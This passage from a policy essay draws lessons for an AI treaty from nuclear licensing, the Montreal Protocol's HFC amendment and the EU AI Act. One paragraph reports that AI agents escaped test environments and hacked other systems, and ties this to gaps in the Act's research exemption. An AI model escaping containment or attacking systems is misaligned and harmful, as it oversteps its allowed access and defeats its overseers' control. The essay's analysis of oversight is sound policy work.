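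Many critics now make the opposite complaint, that the NRC is so slow and demanding that it keeps out reactors safer than the ones already running. They often point out that the first reactor to go from application to commercial operation entirely under the NRC did so only in 2023, in Georgia. They also cite NuScale, whose small reactor can cool itself without pumps or outside power. NuScale applied for design approval at the end of 2016 and got the final certification in 2023. It says it spent more than $500 million developing the design and preparing the application. Meanwhile, the NRC has extended the licences of many old reactors from 40 years to 60, and of some to 80.

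The NRC's defenders blame economics more than regulation. American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. The plan for NuScale's first power plant, in Idaho, was abandoned in 2023 because the expected price of its electricity had risen too far, although the company already had its certification. In 2022 the NRC rejected Oklo's application for another new kind of reactor, saying the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a refusal is obstruction or the regulator doing its job.

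Both complaints could be true of the same regulator, which might be too lenient with familiar plants and too strict with unfamiliar ones. The imagined treaty officials made the first mistake when they approved a general agent because its methods were on their list. An accident leads to an inquiry, but nobody investigates the deaths from air pollution that an unbuilt reactor might have prevented.

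Politicians have since pushed for the NRC to be less restrictive. In 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. The following year President Trump ordered it to set deadlines of no more than 18 months for decisions on new reactors. Some safety experts now fear that regulation will become lenient again.

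An AI licensing body could go through the same cycle. If it approved a run that went wrong, its officials might refuse anything new for the next decade, including better ways to read a model's reasoning. If it held up a profitable industry, politicians might order it to hurry. A rule separating the job of promoting AI from licensing it would remove one obvious conflict of interest, but it would prevent neither of these reactions.

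### A treaty that worked and had to be repaired

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most encouraging precedent. Governments agreed to cut the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. They rated each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, which compares the damage done by one tonne of it with that done by a tonne of CFC-11, a gas once common in foam and refrigeration. Officials calculate a country's total for a group of chemicals by multiplying the tonnes of each by its ozone-depleting potential and adding up the results.

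Unlike the blue whale unit, these weights measured the harm the treaty was meant to prevent. *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (2024) concludes that the phase-out has put the ozone layer on a path to recovery. A UN Environment Programme (UNEP) report finds that the signs of recovery are increasingly clear, especially over the Antarctic and in the upper stratosphere.

But the measure of harm to ozone did not count other kinds of harm. Manufacturers replaced many of the banned chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The table gives the protocol's weights for three chemicals that refrigerators and air conditioners have used. The warming weight compares the warming caused by a tonne of each chemical over a century with that caused by a tonne of carbon dioxide.

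| Chemical | Ozone weight | Warming weight |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-12, an early refrigerant | 1 | 10,900 |
| HCFC-22, a temporary replacement | 0.055 | 1,810 |
| HFC-134a, a later replacement | 0 | 1,430 |

A company that replaced 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 with 1,000 tonnes of HFC-134a cut its ozone total to zero and its warming total by 87 percent. But the protocol did not limit HFCs. If sales of HFC-134a grew nearly eightfold as more people bought air conditioners, the warming total would return to its original level while the ozone total stayed at zero.

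Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding HFCs to the treaty in 2009, according to *Saving the Planet by Degrees* (2021) by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. Governments agreed in 2016 in Kigali, Rwanda. Mongabay's *The HFC challenge* (2021) reports that the Kigali Amendment came into force in 2019 and requires cuts of 80 to 85 percent by the late 2040s. The fluorocarbon industry's *Kigali Amendment* cites a scientific forecast that HFCs would add 0.04°C to global temperatures in 2100 with the controls and 0.3 to 0.5°C without them.

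By the amendment's tenth anniversary, 173 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, according to UNEP. By adding HFCs, the first chemicals in the protocol that don't damage ozone, governments stretched its scope to deal with a side effect of its success. They justified this by pointing to the protocol's parent treaty, which also covers harmful climate effects of changes to the ozone layer.

This was possible partly because scientists could measure the harm directly, by sampling the air and watching the ozone layer, and didn't have to wait for a country to admit a violation. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of CFC-11 were rising when they should have been falling, and traced much of the increase to eastern China. China cracked down on illegal production, and emissions fell again.

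Substitutes were also available or nearly so. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals, and some of them expected to profit from selling the replacements. Richer countries set up a fund to help poorer ones switch.

Governments could also tighten the rules without starting again. In Mongabay's *Ever-evolving Montreal Protocol a model for environmental treaties* (2021), Megumi Seki of the protocol's secretariat says it took "a step-by-step, not a cold-turkey approach". At least every four years, three expert panels review the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its costs. Governments can then speed up the cuts to a chemical already on the list. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries is enough, and the change binds everyone. In the whaling commission, by contrast, a government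 that lost the vote could opt out.

Some of the success may be due to the substitutes for CFCs rather than the treaty. If replacing CFCs had been ruinously expensive, expert panels and flexible voting might have achieved little. Campaigners also dispute how complete the success is. The protocol exempts chemicals that factories use to make other products. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Maximising the Montreal Protocol’s Potential for Urgent Global Climate Action* estimates that the production of fluorine-based chemicals, and the illegal production and use of controlled ones, together release the equivalent of 870 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. It calls for tighter exemptions and better monitoring.

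For AI, the best imitation would be a grade that measured the harm itself, but dangerous models can't be detected by sampling the air, as CFCs can. The shift to reinforcement learning that Kaplan expects under a perplexity ceiling would resemble the shift from CFCs to HFCs, except that reinforcement learning may be riskier than the pre-training it replaces, whereas a tonne of HFC-134a did less damage than the CFC it replaced.

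### Europe's AI Act and the research exemption

AI law is too new to judge in the same way, but the European Union's AI Act has already changed in ways that matter for a treaty. The Act became law in 2024 and grades AI mainly by use. It bans some uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and places heavier duties on "high-risk" uses, such as choosing whom to hire. It also presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

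Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The European Commission had argued that companies could not comply properly because the technical standards were late, while critics saw the delay as a concession to industry. Both explanations could be true, and the delay alone doesn't show which mattered more. The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of people, so lawmakers were not simply weakening the Act.

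The dispute over research is more relevant to training runs. The Act exempts research, testing and development of AI before a company puts it on the market. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. But some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

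The EU AI Act's research exemption makes sense for products that can hurt people only once someone sells them. It fits frontier AI badly, because a model can escape or attack other computers while its developer is still testing it. An international agreement on training runs would have to cover the development period, which the exemption leaves out. If negotiators copied the exemption, a developer could avoid the agreement's rules by describing the whole run as research.

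### Fixed rules and expert judgement

The whaling commission had one of the most rigid rules of all, so its record counts against concluding from the banking study that fixed rules are safer than expert judgement. Whether a regime kept to its purpose depended heavily on what its rule measured, who supplied the figures and who could change the rule.

| Regime | What officials graded by | Who supplied the figures | How the grading could change |
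|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling | Oil per whale | Whaling fleets | Three-quarters vote, with an opt-out |
| Banking | Chance that a borrower defaults | Banks | Negotiation of a new accord |
| Nuclear power | Experts' judgement of a safety analysis | Reactor companies | Decisions by the agency, Congress or the president |
| Ozone | Damage per tonne | Governments, with outside checks of the air | Regular reviews, and votes that bind everyone |

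Outsiders can see when someone breaks a fixed rule, and an official can't quietly decide that a blue whale is worth three fin whales. But if the rule is wrong, everyone can obey it and still do great damage. A bad rule can also last for decades, because those who profit from it have to agree to change it.

Expert judgement can deal with cases that nobody foresaw, such as a reactor that cools itself, but it is also easier to manipulate and hard to check afterwards. It worked worst where the people estimating the risk would save money if the estimate was low. Much of the problem at the German banks was that their experts, though excellent, worked for the banks themselves.

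The ozone treaty combined binding numerical limits with advice from independent experts on when to tighten them. The experts could not excuse a country for exceeding its limit on the grounds that its factories were run responsibly. An equivalent AI agreement would set a fixed limit on the size of training runs, and outside scientists could recommend lowering it or adding a new restriction, such as a ban on scoring a model's written reasoning. Licensing would require much more of its experts, because they would also have to decide which developers could go ahead.

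These cases can't show how often graded regimes fail. People remember the whaling regime because it went very badly and the ozone regime because it went very well. If only one regime in ten failed badly, someone who looked at forty would still find about four failures to write about. Regimes that did a reasonable job, such as many rules for boilers or lifts, rarely appear in such comparisons.

It is also impossible to observe what would have happened without these regimes. The first limit on Antarctic whaling was about two-thirds of the average catch before the war, so the commission may have slowed the killing even though it failed to stop it. Banks might have taken greater risks without risk weights. The German study comes closest to a fair test because it compares loans under two systems at the same time, but it covers one country and gives little evidence of what would have happened with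 no capital rules.

Each regime also had several features that might explain its result. The ozone treaty had good measurements, cheap substitutes, few producers and flexible voting, and one success is not enough to show which of these were necessary. An AI treaty would share at least one of these features, since few companies make advanced chips, but it would lack a direct measure of the harm.

The cases are also a poor guide to how quickly an AI agreement would have to adapt. Even under the ozone treaty, the most adaptable of the four, countries took seven years to get from the first proposal on HFCs to an agreement. If the FLOP needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year, as MIRI's drafters assume, it would fall about 2,000-fold in seven years.
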